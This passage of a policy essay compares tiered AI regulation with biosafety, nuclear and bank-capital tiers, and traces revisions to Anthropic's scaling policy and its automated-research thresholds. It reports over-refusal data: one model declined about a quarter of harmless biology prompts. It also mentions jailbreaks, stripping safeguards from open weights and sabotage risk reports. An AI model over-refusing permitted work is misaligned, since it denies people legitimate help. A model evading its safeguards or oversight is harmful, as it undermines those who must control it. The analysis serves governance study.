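Sending a flagged question to an older model reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Opus 5, which receives the flagged biology questions, is itself in the CB-1 category and has its own safeguards. The arrangement works as long as the older model is clearly weaker at the dangerous tasks, and Anthropic will have to keep checking this as it replaces the older models too.

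OpenAI has a similar scheme for biologists, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. It offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that have contracts with OpenAI, which first checks their biosafety and security controls, among other things. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards cause considerable friction for some legitimate researchers. Both companies check the institution that wants access, roughly as the select agent rules do. But each company chooses its own criteria, so a university that one accepts may not satisfy the other.

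### BioTIER

BioTIER, the biology benchmark that the nonprofit SecureBio published in 2026, applies tiers to questions. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts, and every prompt passed three rounds of review. Marshall and colleagues sorted the prompts into three sets, each with a recommended access rule.

| Set | Prompts | Example of the subject matter | Who should get an answer |
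|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Getting around the screening of DNA orders | Nobody except vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | General methods of virus engineering | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and basic facts about risky topics | Everyone |

The researchers ran each prompt ten times on 52 models from ten developers and recorded whether the model gave a real answer. Models should refuse the first two sets, 398 prompts in total, when the user is an ordinary member of the public. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of these and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Most of the harmless questions it failed to answer were ones that the specialists had deliberately placed near the boundary, so it probably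 blocks much less than a quarter of everyday biology questions.

Refusals also changed after release. The team retested four models on July 2, weeks after the original tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen by 28 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15 and Grok 4.20's by 12. Claude Opus 4.8's was unchanged. Gemini's refusals of harmless questions barely rose, which suggests that better filters can reduce both kinds of error. A regulator who had tiered these models by their safeguards in May would have had three of the four wrong by July.

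The most serious problem for graded access is that users can go elsewhere. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 restricted prompts, and adding the next five most useful models raised the total only to 388. A strict company therefore protects the public only where its model can provide information that permissive models can't. BioTIER counted incorrect answers too, so these figures could overstate the help available. But it sent each question as a single message in English, with no follow-up and no attempt to get around the safeguards, and a determined person would do more.

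Verifying scientists is difficult too. Marshall and colleagues list shared passwords, forged credentials and oversight that varies between institutions, and point out that checking who someone is doesn't establish what they intend.

### Whether AI has an equivalent of selling electricity

Governments regulate nuclear power in tiers based on nuclear material, even though its electricity is widely useful, from heating homes to running factories and hospitals. They can do so because the dangerous steps, enriching uranium and separating plutonium from spent fuel, take place in a few specialized plants that regulators license separately. Using the electricity doesn't help a customer build a bomb. A whole country can also have nuclear power without carrying out the dangerous steps itself. The United Arab Emirates runs four large reactors on imported fuel, having promised the United States in 2009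 that it would neither enrich uranium nor reprocess spent fuel.

The separation between civilian and weapons uses of uranium is imperfect, because enriching it for reactors takes well over half of the work needed to make it weapons-grade. But this problem is confined to enrichment plants, where inspectors can watch for further enrichment.

Similarly, a company can sell a model's answers while keeping the weights on its own servers. But the same weights and chips produce both harmless and dangerous answers, so a filter has to read the text to tell them apart. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so even a filter can't be relied on.

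The separation is more promising for biology than for hacking. Only a tiny part of biological knowledge could help cause a catastrophe, and a developer can try to leave that part out of the training data, as Marshall and colleagues recommend for their most dangerous set. If that worked, the weights would lack that knowledge and a jailbreak would have little to release, though the model might still work some of it out.

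Hacking skill comes largely from being good at programming, as Opus 5 shows, so a developer can't remove it without making the model worse at its most popular use. Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 find software flaws but not exploit them is reasonable, though a skilled attacker can still use the model to find a flaw and then write the exploit alone.

### Tiers by use

Another way to deal with general-purpose models is to assign risk tiers to their uses instead. The EU AI Act does this alongside its compute threshold for models. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and lists others as high-risk, including screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness, marking exams and helping officials examine asylum claims. Anyone who supplies an AI system for a high-risk purpose must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs and allow for human oversight.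 A company that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a system for ranking job applicants takes on these duties.

Risk tiers based on use catch harms that tiers based on models miss. A simple program that rejects applicants from certain neighborhoods needs very little compute and would score zero on every test of dangerous capabilities. Tiers based on use also avoid burdening low-risk work such as translation, however powerful the model. They work well even when models are copied, because regulators can still find and fine an employer who downloads an open-weight model to rank applicants.

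The scheme is weak because it depends on people having a stated purpose. Toh and Jain therefore let the declared purpose raise a system's tier but never lower it. An educational program built on a frontier model would go into their top tier, which only vetted organizations may use. Otherwise, any developer could call its model a tutor to avoid that tier. But the rule would also make a school apply for vetting before its pupils could get help with algebra from the best available model. Fable 5.2 already offers them that help, with dangerous requests filtered out.

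People who want a weapon don't declare a purpose. Tiers based on use therefore suit harms that identifiable organizations cause in ordinary business, such as unfair hiring or careless lending. To assess the risk from terrorists and criminal hackers, a regulator has to look at what the model can do, how well its filters work and who holds the weights.

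## Bank size and the size of AI developers

A regulator who cannot rank models reliably could rank the companies that build them. A company has an address, accounts and managers whom a court can fine, and unlike a model, it cannot be copied. Officials can also give a company duties before they know what its next model can do. Bank supervisors have the most developed scheme for sorting institutions into tiers.

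### How supervisors score a bank

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from the major economies, writes the method for identifying global systemically important banks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation between governments, publishes the resulting list each November.

The rulebook chapter, the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, defines a bank's score as the average of five equally weighted categories, which contain 13 indicators between them. For each indicator, supervisors compare the bank with a sample made up of the world's 75 largest banks and a few others:

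indicator score = 10,000 × (the bank's amount / the sample's total).

A bank with 3% of the sample's total therefore scores 300. The table shows one indicator from each category, with totals for the end of 2024 from the Basel Committee's web page *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*.

| Category (20% each) | Example of an indicator | Sample total | 4% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Loans, investments and other exposures | €112.3 trillion | €4.5 trillion |
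| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms | €11.3 trillion | €0.45 trillion |
| Substitutability | Assets held in custody for clients | €227.9 trillion | €9.1 trillion |
| Complexity | Face value of privately traded derivatives | €715.9 trillion | €28.6 trillion |
| Cross-border activity | Claims on foreign borrowers | €26.5 trillion | €1.1 trillion |

A bank with a 4% share of each of the 13 totals scores 400 on every indicator, and therefore 400 in every category and overall. The cutoff for the list is 130, and the tiers above it, which supervisors call buckets, are each 100 points wide. The last column below counts the banks on the November 25, 2026 list, as reported by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 in *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026).

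| Score | Extra capital | Banks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | 5, including HSBC and Citigroup |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | 7, including Barclays and UBS |
| 130–229 | 1.0% | 16, including Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo |

The bank with 400 points falls in the 2% bucket, so supervisors set its surcharge at 2% of its risk-weighted assets. Risky loans count for more than safe ones in this total. If the bank has €2 trillion of risk-weighted assets, it must hold an extra €40 billion of common equity. Common equity is the shareholders' own money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything.

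A bank's size, measured by its total exposures, is only a fifth of its score. A bank with 4% of the sample's exposures and no share of the other categories would score 80 and stay off the list of global systemically important banks. The Basel Committee also caps the substitutability category at 500 points, because the few banks that dominate custody and payments were scoring higher than it had intended. A bank with 10% of the substitutability totals and 4% of the totals in the other four categories would score 520 without the cap and 420 with it, so the cap lowers its capital surcharge from 2.5% to 2%.

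Banks do move between buckets. BNP Paribas's surcharge will rise to 2% and that of the Japanese bank MUFG will fall to 1%, according to *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* (Walker, 2026). The FSB found that changes in complexity influenced the 2026 scores most, and it explained the previous year's moves in much the same way (FSB, 2025).

The cutoff of 130 has not changed since the committee set it using data from the end of 2012. It has lasted because the scores are shares of the sample's total. The sample's total exposures grew by 69% between 2013 and 2024, so a bank whose exposures stayed the same lost about 41% of its size score. Because the exposures needed to reach the cutoff rise as the sample's total grows, the scheme works like the threshold that Kumar and Manning tested for AI, which moves with the largest training run and covers roughly the same number of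 models each year. A moving threshold suits banks because the damage from a failure depends on the failed bank's share of the system and on whether other banks can take over its customers.

### Keeping the score honest

Even this scheme needs frequent revision. Some banks shrink their balance sheets just before the year-end reporting date to lower their scores, a practice called window dressing. The Basel Committee (2024) proposed scoring them on averages over the year instead. In October 2026 it issued final amendments against window dressing and opened a consultation on the whole method (Basel Committee, 2026). One change under discussion would raise the size at which a bank outside the main sample must publish its indicators from €200 billion to €350 billion. Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, calculates that this would cut the number of these banks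 that must publish by 60%.

Governments also disagree about what to count. European rules discount business between countries in the EU's banking union, which halves BNP Paribas's measured cross-border activity, according to *EU carve-out halves BNP Paribas’ cross-border G-Sib activity* (Mok, 2026). The United States instead adds its own, tougher calculation. Six American banks face higher surcharges under it than under the Basel method, and *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) reports that the difference has never been larger.

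The Federal Reserve is about to finish revising its GSIB surcharge. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reports that the Fed may also index the fixed-dollar thresholds in its own rules every five years. That interval is reasonable for banks, but if algorithms improved threefold each year, the compute needed for a given AI ability would fall by a factor of 243 over the same period.

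### What a bank's size stands for

The Basel Committee scores the damage that a bank's failure would do to everyone else, "rather than the likelihood that a failure could occur." A large bank's customers are hard for its rivals to absorb quickly, and its collapse is more likely to frighten depositors elsewhere. The expected damage is

chance of failure × damage if it fails.

The score estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do, and the surcharge makes that failure less likely. If one bank's failure would do five times as much damage as another's, supervisors can make the expected damage equal by requiring the first bank to hold enough capital to make its failure a fifth as likely. American supervisors used a version of this reasoning to set their surcharges.

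An AI developer's product can hurt people even when the developer is financially sound. If a model gives a novice accurate help with a pathogen, the model has worked as designed, and the developer may be having its most profitable year. More capital wouldn't make that help less useful to the novice or any resulting outbreak less severe.

If an AI developer failed, hospitals and software companies that rely solely on its model would have to switch in a hurry. Customers faced a similar disruption when they lost access to Claude Fable 5 for a few weeks in the summer of 2026. A bankrupt developer's creditors might also sell its weights to a careless buyer. A score like the one used for banks could estimate the disruption to customers fairly well, because that disruption depends on the developer's market share and how easily customers can switch. But lawmakers who write frontier AI bills worry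 mostly about weapons, hacking and loss of control.

Size could still matter for misuse because a company with more customers probably has more malicious ones. If one user in ten million wants to make a weapon, a service with a billion users has about 100 such people and one with ten million users has one. But malicious users aren't spread evenly across services. They look for the model that is easiest to misuse, which may come from a small company with poor filters or from a developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing from them.

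### Silicon Valley Bank

Size tiers have also failed in banking, the field they were designed for. Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology start-ups, had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, roughly three times as much as three years earlier. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. About 94% of its deposits were above the limit for federal insurance, so depositors had reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On March 9, 2023, they withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

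The bank was small on the G-SIB scale, with assets of about €196 billion, or 0.19% of the sample's exposures, and a size score of 19. If it had held the same share of every other indicator, its overall score would have been about a seventh of the cutoff. Yet two days after closing it, the government declared that its failure threatened the financial system and guaranteed all its deposits, including the uninsured ones. Signature Bank in New York failed the same weekend, and First Republic, another California bank, failed in May.

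The score missed this because it measures each bank separately, by its share of global activity, and doesn't measure how closely its weaknesses resemble those of other banks. Many middle-sized banks had the same losses on bonds, and some had the same kind of nervous depositors, so when one failed, customers of the others learned what to worry about.

Silicon Valley Bank also faced lighter American rules because of its size. Since 2019, the United States has sorted its large banks into four categories, and banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets have usually fallen into the lightest. Silicon Valley Bank could leave the paper losses on many of its bonds out of its capital, and it was exempt from the main liquidity rule, which requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of withdrawals. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure found that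 the bank would have been about 9% short of that requirement in December 2022 under the older, stricter rules.

The review also faulted the bank's managers and the Fed's supervisors. Examiners had 31 unresolved criticisms of the bank when it failed, about three times the average for its peers, and had been slow to force it to act on them. So putting the bank in a stricter class might not have saved it. But its growth made the delay worse, because stricter requirements reached it in stages after it crossed $100 billion in assets, and its first Fed stress test was not due until 2024.

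The size tiers ranked banks in roughly the right order. The damage was smaller than a giant bank's failure would have caused, since most Americans' banking carried on as usual. The G-SIB score is also not meant to predict which banks will fail, and Credit Suisse, which was on the list, needed an emergency takeover by UBS that same month. The problem was that supervisors required too little of banks below the threshold, which they had treated as nearly safe.

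### Revenue and research spending

The American state laws on frontier AI combine a compute threshold with a test of the developer's size. California's SB 53 requires any developer of a frontier model to publish a report when it releases one and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies, must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use of their models. New York and Illinois follow California's approach, as does a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

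The revenue test makes most sense as a measure of who can afford the paperwork. A company with $500 million in revenue can hire a safety team that a ten-person start-up may be unable to afford. But a law that uses revenue to assign duties about danger assumes that companies with more revenue are also more dangerous. A year after the law passed, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, listed which companies the law should cover among the design choices that California still had to make.

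In a proposal Carnegie published in 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan argued for a threshold based on research spending. They reasoned that a frontier company's risks come from all its activities, including work that never leads to a released product, so the properties of any single model are a poor place to start. The ATOMIC Act's cutoff of $2 billion invested over five years is the same kind of test. Spending has a practical advantage over revenue as a measure because companies spend money before they earn it. Safe Superintelligence, a company co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without releasing a product.

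The table applies both tests to three difficult cases.

| Developer | Revenue above $500 million | High research spending | Possible danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm that retrains an open-weight model | No | No | High, if the original model is capable |
| State laboratory that sells nothing | No | Yes, if the law applies to governments | High |
| Rich company with a weak model | Yes | Perhaps | Low |

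A small firm that modifies a released model is the hardest case for both tests. Someone else has already paid for the training, so the firm can remove a strong model's refusals, or train it further on virology, for very little money. No plausible size cutoff would cover this firm without also covering thousands of harmless ones. A regulator would have to put duties on the company that released the weights, and that company may be in another country.

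A revenue test misses government laboratories entirely. A spending test would catch them in principle, but governments commonly exempt their own weapons programs, and a state legislature has no authority over a foreign government's laboratory. State ownership is less of a problem in bank regulation because it does not keep a bank off the G-SIB list. The five Chinese banks on the list are all large and state-owned, and they still report their indicators and hold the extra capital because China has agreed to apply the Basel rules.

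Wrongly regulating a rich company mostly wastes money. A retailer with $50 billion in revenue that trains a mediocre model above the compute line would have to write a safety framework for it. That might take a few employees several months, which the retailer could easily afford. The cost would be higher if the law required expensive trials or security strong enough to stop foreign intelligence services. Since these errors are cheap, a regulator could reasonably tolerate many of them to miss fewer dangerous developers.

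Fast growth can also put a developer in the wrong class for a while, as it did with Silicon Valley Bank. Anthropic's revenue in 2023 was at most about $100 million, according to its chief executive. A revenue test like California's would have left the company in the lighter class for all of 2024, when its models were already among the best in the world. Using the current quarter's revenue instead of the previous year's would shorten the delay. Anthropic's June framework would also shorten it, because either high revenue or high research spending is enough to meet its test.

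A company could also deliberately try to stay below a cutoff, much as banks adjust their year-end accounts to look smaller. It might put its research in a separate firm that sells nothing, which California's rule on affiliates is meant to prevent. Research spending is easier to disguise than chips or electricity, because a company has some freedom to decide whether an engineer's salary counts as AI research or ordinary product work.

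### Dangers that belong to the company

The case for tiering developers is much stronger when the danger comes from what a company does internally. A rule that applies at release does not affect an unreleased model, but employees may be using that model to write code, run experiments and manage computer systems. The OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's conjecture in May 2026 was internal. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, argues that internal systems are among the least regulated even though they often include a developer's most capable models. The EU's law imposes some duties before release, but it largely does not cover tools that a company never intends to sell.

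California's duty to report on internal use applies only to companies with high revenue. A well-funded laboratory that uses its models only internally would therefore not have to report. For this duty, research spending is a better test than revenue.

Automated research is the danger most closely tied to a developer's size. Singer and colleagues warn that California will have to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research, which could make capabilities grow very quickly. How much research a company's models can do depends partly on how many copies it can run. One of Nvidia's A100 chips could produce at most about 160 tokens a second from the trillion-weight model described earlier. If each copy works at 50 tokens a second, a company with 100,000 chips could run about 310,000 copies and one with 100 chips about 310. Real systems manage far fewer, but the ratio between the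 two companies would be about the same. Chips are physical objects that a regulator can count, so a company's computing capacity could serve as a measure of this danger, roughly as exposures do for a bank.

Security is also a property of the company, which usually keeps all its weights and training methods behind the same network and staff checks, so it makes sense to inspect the company and not each model. A large developer can afford good security, but its size doesn't guarantee that it will buy it, just as Silicon Valley Bank could have afforded better risk management. Inspectors can use a size tier to choose which companies to visit, but they would still have to check each company's security.

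### Safety buffers for AI

Mehta's proposal, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, is the closest copy yet of the banking scheme. It would create a class of "Systemically Important AI Institutions" whose failure or compromise would seriously affect other companies. A laboratory would qualify because of its capabilities, its share of computing power or the number of other systems that depend on it. Its duties would grow with its overall footprint, regardless of what any single model could do.

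The scheme also scores individual models. The main score, Effective Compute-at-Risk, is

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*,

where *C* is the model's effective training compute, *A* is its autonomy and *R* is its reach. Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, with 1 for the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry, so these two factors are relative in the same way as a bank's score.

Multiplying the factors can give low scores to internal models that the scheme is meant to cover. Suppose an unreleased model has *C* = 10^27 and full autonomy but a reach of only 0.02, because only the company's staff use it. Its score is 2 × 10^25. An older public model with *C* = 10^26, an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 1 scores 5 × 10^25. Mehta anticipates part of this problem and sets a minimum reach for capable models. A minimum of 0.1 would raise the internal model's score to 10^26, twice the public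 model's, while a minimum of 0.03 would leave it below. The ranking therefore depends on the minimum reach, and nobody has yet worked out how to choose it.

A second measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, and gives more weight to testers who are independent and have fuller access. Mehta's provisional weights are 1 for testers with full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for those who can only send it questions. If fully independent government testers spend 1,000 hours sending questions, those hours count as 200, whereas with full access they would count as 1,000. This gives a company that wants a good score a reason to open its models to outsiders. A third measure, the Alignment Robustness Score, records how consistently the model follows its safety rules under pressure.

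Models with high compute-at-risk or low robustness would need stronger safeguards, such as tighter network isolation, access to fewer tools, more audits and slower deployment. These requirements would also tighten across the industry when capabilities rise quickly, just as bank supervisors can demand more capital during a credit boom. Mehta wants to measure the trend over weeks or a few quarters, rather than the several years used in banking, and to tighten the rules immediately after a dangerous test result. This would avoid much of the delay seen with Silicon Valley Bank and with a test based on the previous year's revenue.

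The proposal also addresses shared weaknesses. A jailbreak that works on one company's agent may work on similar agents elsewhere before any company has finished its own review, much as bond losses affected many banks at once. A government clearinghouse would collect reports from all the laboratories and send them to specialists who could warn the others. Mehta presents the whole proposal as a voluntary pilot because no American agency has the authority to require it, and nobody has tried it.

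When loans go bad, a bank's capital buffer covers the losses, so the shareholders' €40 billion pays for the first €40 billion even if every supervisor missed the problem. Extra audits and testing hours can make an AI accident less likely, but they can't pay for the damage afterward. A larger buffer of testing is therefore only as meaningful as the evidence that another thousand hours finds problems the previous thousand missed.

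## AI Safety Levels, a scale modelled on biosafety levels

Nobody has tried Mehta's buffers, but Anthropic has used a scale modelled on biosafety levels for three years. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since, usually with a note explaining the changes. Version 3.4, from July 2026, was still the latest in early November. The company wrote these notes about its own rules, so they probably present it favourably, but several openly describe what went wrong.

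### The scale in 2023

Anthropic (2023) defined AI safety levels, or ASLs, "modeled loosely after" the biosafety levels. Each level described what a model could do and set controls on how its weights were stored and how people could use it.

| Level | Models it described | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously harmless ones, such as a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to matter (Claude 2, the company's model at the time) | Security against opportunistic thieves, training to refuse harmful requests |
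| ASL-3 | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of acting and copying itself without human help | Security against criminal hackers, release only after experts fail to extract dangerous help |
| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic promised to write the tests for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, and to do the same for each higher level. It also promised to pause training if its models were about to outgrow its safety measures.

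Anthropic recognized from the start that the analogy had a weakness. The highest biosafety level covers pathogens that exist, whereas the higher ASLs were for systems nobody had built. The company therefore left those levels undefined and planned to define them as it got closer to building such systems.

That is safe only if a developer notices in time that it is getting close, so Anthropic planned a margin. It designed its tests to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, and it planned to repeat them whenever effective compute grew fourfold. At worst, a model would fall just short of triggering one test and have four times as much effective compute by the next. That is two-thirds of the dangerous amount, which leaves a factor of 1.5 to spare.

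The arithmetic works, but it needs a test that triggers at a known distance from a danger nobody has seen. In a review of the policy's first year, available on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin and had no technique for predicting such margins with confidence.

### Loosening the levels

In October 2024, Anthropic redefined an ASL as a set of safeguards. The term had previously also referred to models, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The change in meaning was limited, because a footnote in the 2023 policy had already made safeguards the main meaning, and a biosafety level is also a set of precautions. But the new definition let the company attach different safeguards to different abilities. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a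 model that could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher would need ASL-3 protection for its weights, but not the ASL-3 controls on customers' use.

The October revision also replaced the list of tests chosen in advance with a requirement that Anthropic show, from all the evidence, that a model was well below each capability threshold, or else treat the model as having crossed it. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand.

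One of Anthropic's 2023 cutoffs required ASL-3 for any model that could complete half the tasks on a list that tested acting and copying itself without human help. Anthropic later decided that these abilities didn't justify ASL-3, and made the cutoff a checkpoint that prompted more testing.

Anthropic also lengthened the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. It argued that the shorter interval led to rushed tests, which is plausible, but a laboratory with an outside inspector could not have given itself the extension.

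In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level before its models reached the one below, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels." A model can reach one threshold long before another, so no natural set of abilities defined ASL-4.

### ASL-3 as a precaution

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company used them anyway. Opus 4 had done clearly better than the previous model on some of the weapons-related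 tests, so Anthropic could not rule out that it had crossed the threshold. Some outside testers also found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic also wanted practice with the protections before it was sure to need them.

NIH had been similarly cautious with SARS-CoV-2, and eventually had enough evidence to lower the virus's risk group. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections from Opus 4, but nine months later it still described biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity."

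About a week before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard it was about to apply, removing the requirement to stop sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by one of a few employees. The argument is reasonable, but the change did not need approval from anyone outside the company.

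### Version 3

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy, keeping its existing protections but no longer specifying levels above them. Appendix B calls fixed lists of controls for future abilities "overly rigid," and the company now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make about its systems' safety.

Anthropic also split its rules into those it would follow regardless of what its rivals did and those it thought the whole industry should follow. It moved security against theft by governments, roughly Level 4 on RAND's scale, to the second group and dropped the implied promise to pause.

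Explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that its models now passed most of its quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. Passing the tests didn't show that the risk was high, however, and a long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported had not settled the question. Anthropic also cited slow government action and the difficulty of meeting the highest security standards on its own.

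The thresholds for automated research have the most troubled history. One was the ability to do an entry-level researcher's whole job. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than it liked. Two weeks later, just as its models were getting near that threshold, Anthropic replaced it in version 3.0 of its policy. The company did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which partly overlapped with the safety case that crossing the threshold would have required.

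The remaining threshold was a doubling of the pace of AI progress. If compute and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold a year, and doubling the pace would fit two years' growth into one, an 81-fold increase. In April, Anthropic had to clarify that it meant doubling the pace of progress and not researchers' productivity, because doubling productivity would speed up progress by less.

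In July Anthropic revised the definition again. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual pace because companies could not build data centers fast enough, but AI tools doubled it back to normal. This would not count under the new definition, because Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration. It conceded in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

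Within months, the revised definition produced another disputed result. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on unpublished data, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the company's private figures, and that most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned toward "not yet." Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Cotra, a METR researcher who had not worked on the review, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

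On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day, it declared that it had met the threshold as a company, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because a company can meet the threshold through the pace of its research as well as through the abilities of one model. The scale originally classified models, but it now includes a threshold that applies to the company.

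### Which problems come from AI

Suppose biologists had only a voluntary scale for pathogens, and a government made an AI scale compulsory for every developer it could reach. Comparing these two scales would separate the problems that come from AI from those that come from the policy being voluntary.

| Problem | Voluntary scale for pathogens | Compulsory scale for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Levels must describe things nobody has made | Rarely | Yes |
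| Tests go out of date within months | No | Yes |
| Testers cannot tell whether something has crossed a line | Sometimes | Often |
| Rivals can ignore the scale | Yes | Only those out of the government's reach |
| A developer gains by not declaring a line crossed | Yes | Yes, but a regulator could declare it |

The top three rows explain most of the changes in 2024 and March 2025. Anthropic's reasons for giving up fixed tests and for not defining ASL-4 in advance did not involve rivals.

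Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 mainly because of its competitors. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Its first policy, in 2023, took nearly the opposite position. A footnote ruled out using other companies' models to justify lowering a level, because that could start a race to the bottom.

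In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund show that the change was less abrupt than this suggests. The first policy let Anthropic loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, and the second let it do so if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections. The promise to pause had therefore been conditional for some time, though many readers thought it was binding and Anthropic didn't correct them.

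Williams and Freund also describe the incentive in the last row. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have required very costly protections or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Ambiguous tests make this worse, because a company with mixed evidence can honestly reach whichever conclusion costs it less.

Anthropic's record fits this account fairly well. It applied ASL-3 in a doubtful case in 2025, when the burden of doing so was reasonable. Under the 2025 policy, dramatically accelerating AI progress would have required at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop theft by governments. By the time Anthropic declared a similar threshold met in November 2026, its own duties had become research projects, internal monitoring and reports. The declaration appeared in a filing for its planned sale of shares, and Zinner found no separate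 announcement. American law punishes companies that mislead investors, which may have given Anthropic a reason to be candid that its own policy did not provide.

### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Both companies adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's. OpenAI's December 2023 policy rated each kind of risk on four levels, from Low to Critical. In April 2025 it kept only the top two, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical one could open routes that didn't exist before. OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

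Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. By February 2025, a year before Anthropic's rewrite, it had acknowledged that some of its measures would protect society only if other developers adopted them too.

OpenAI faced the same ambiguity as Anthropic. In July 2025, it treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biology without definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. The two companies used different scales but had to make the same precautionary guess within three months of each other, which suggests that the problem lay more in the tests than in the design of either scale.

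### Whether an outside authority would have saved the scale

Biosafety levels have the backing of local committees and of NIH, which can withdraw funding from a university that ignores its guidelines. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels have never had such institutions behind them. A researcher can't move a virus to a lower biosafety level because a competing laboratory is careless with it.

These institutions also help when an assessment is uncertain, because the researcher who wants to do the experiment doesn't make the final decision. An outside body with the same power over AI could have kept the entry-level-researcher threshold in place in February 2026 and decided whether Opus 4.6 had crossed it. Its decision might have been wrong, but the company would not have made the final decision about its own model.

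Anthropic has so far set the conditions for outside reviews of its work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators publish their main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold it to its mission, has been able to request outside reviews since April 2026.

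Anthropic now thinks third parties should decide which developers must make a case for their systems' safety and whether that case is good enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive calls for laws requiring risk assessments, testing, evaluators inside the companies and limits on the speed of development. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic's policy no longer commits it to pausing, but allows it to.

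A regulator would have done more to protect Anthropic's commitments than its definitions of the levels. No regulator could have written useful controls for ASL-4 in 2023, and METR, with far more access than any government inspector has had, still could not settle whether Anthropic had crossed its research threshold. The upper levels therefore stayed blank because AI fits fixed levels poorly, and the company could drop its promises about them because no authority held it to them. No government has tried to run such a scale, so how much of it a regulator could have kept is still a guess.

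### What is left of the scale

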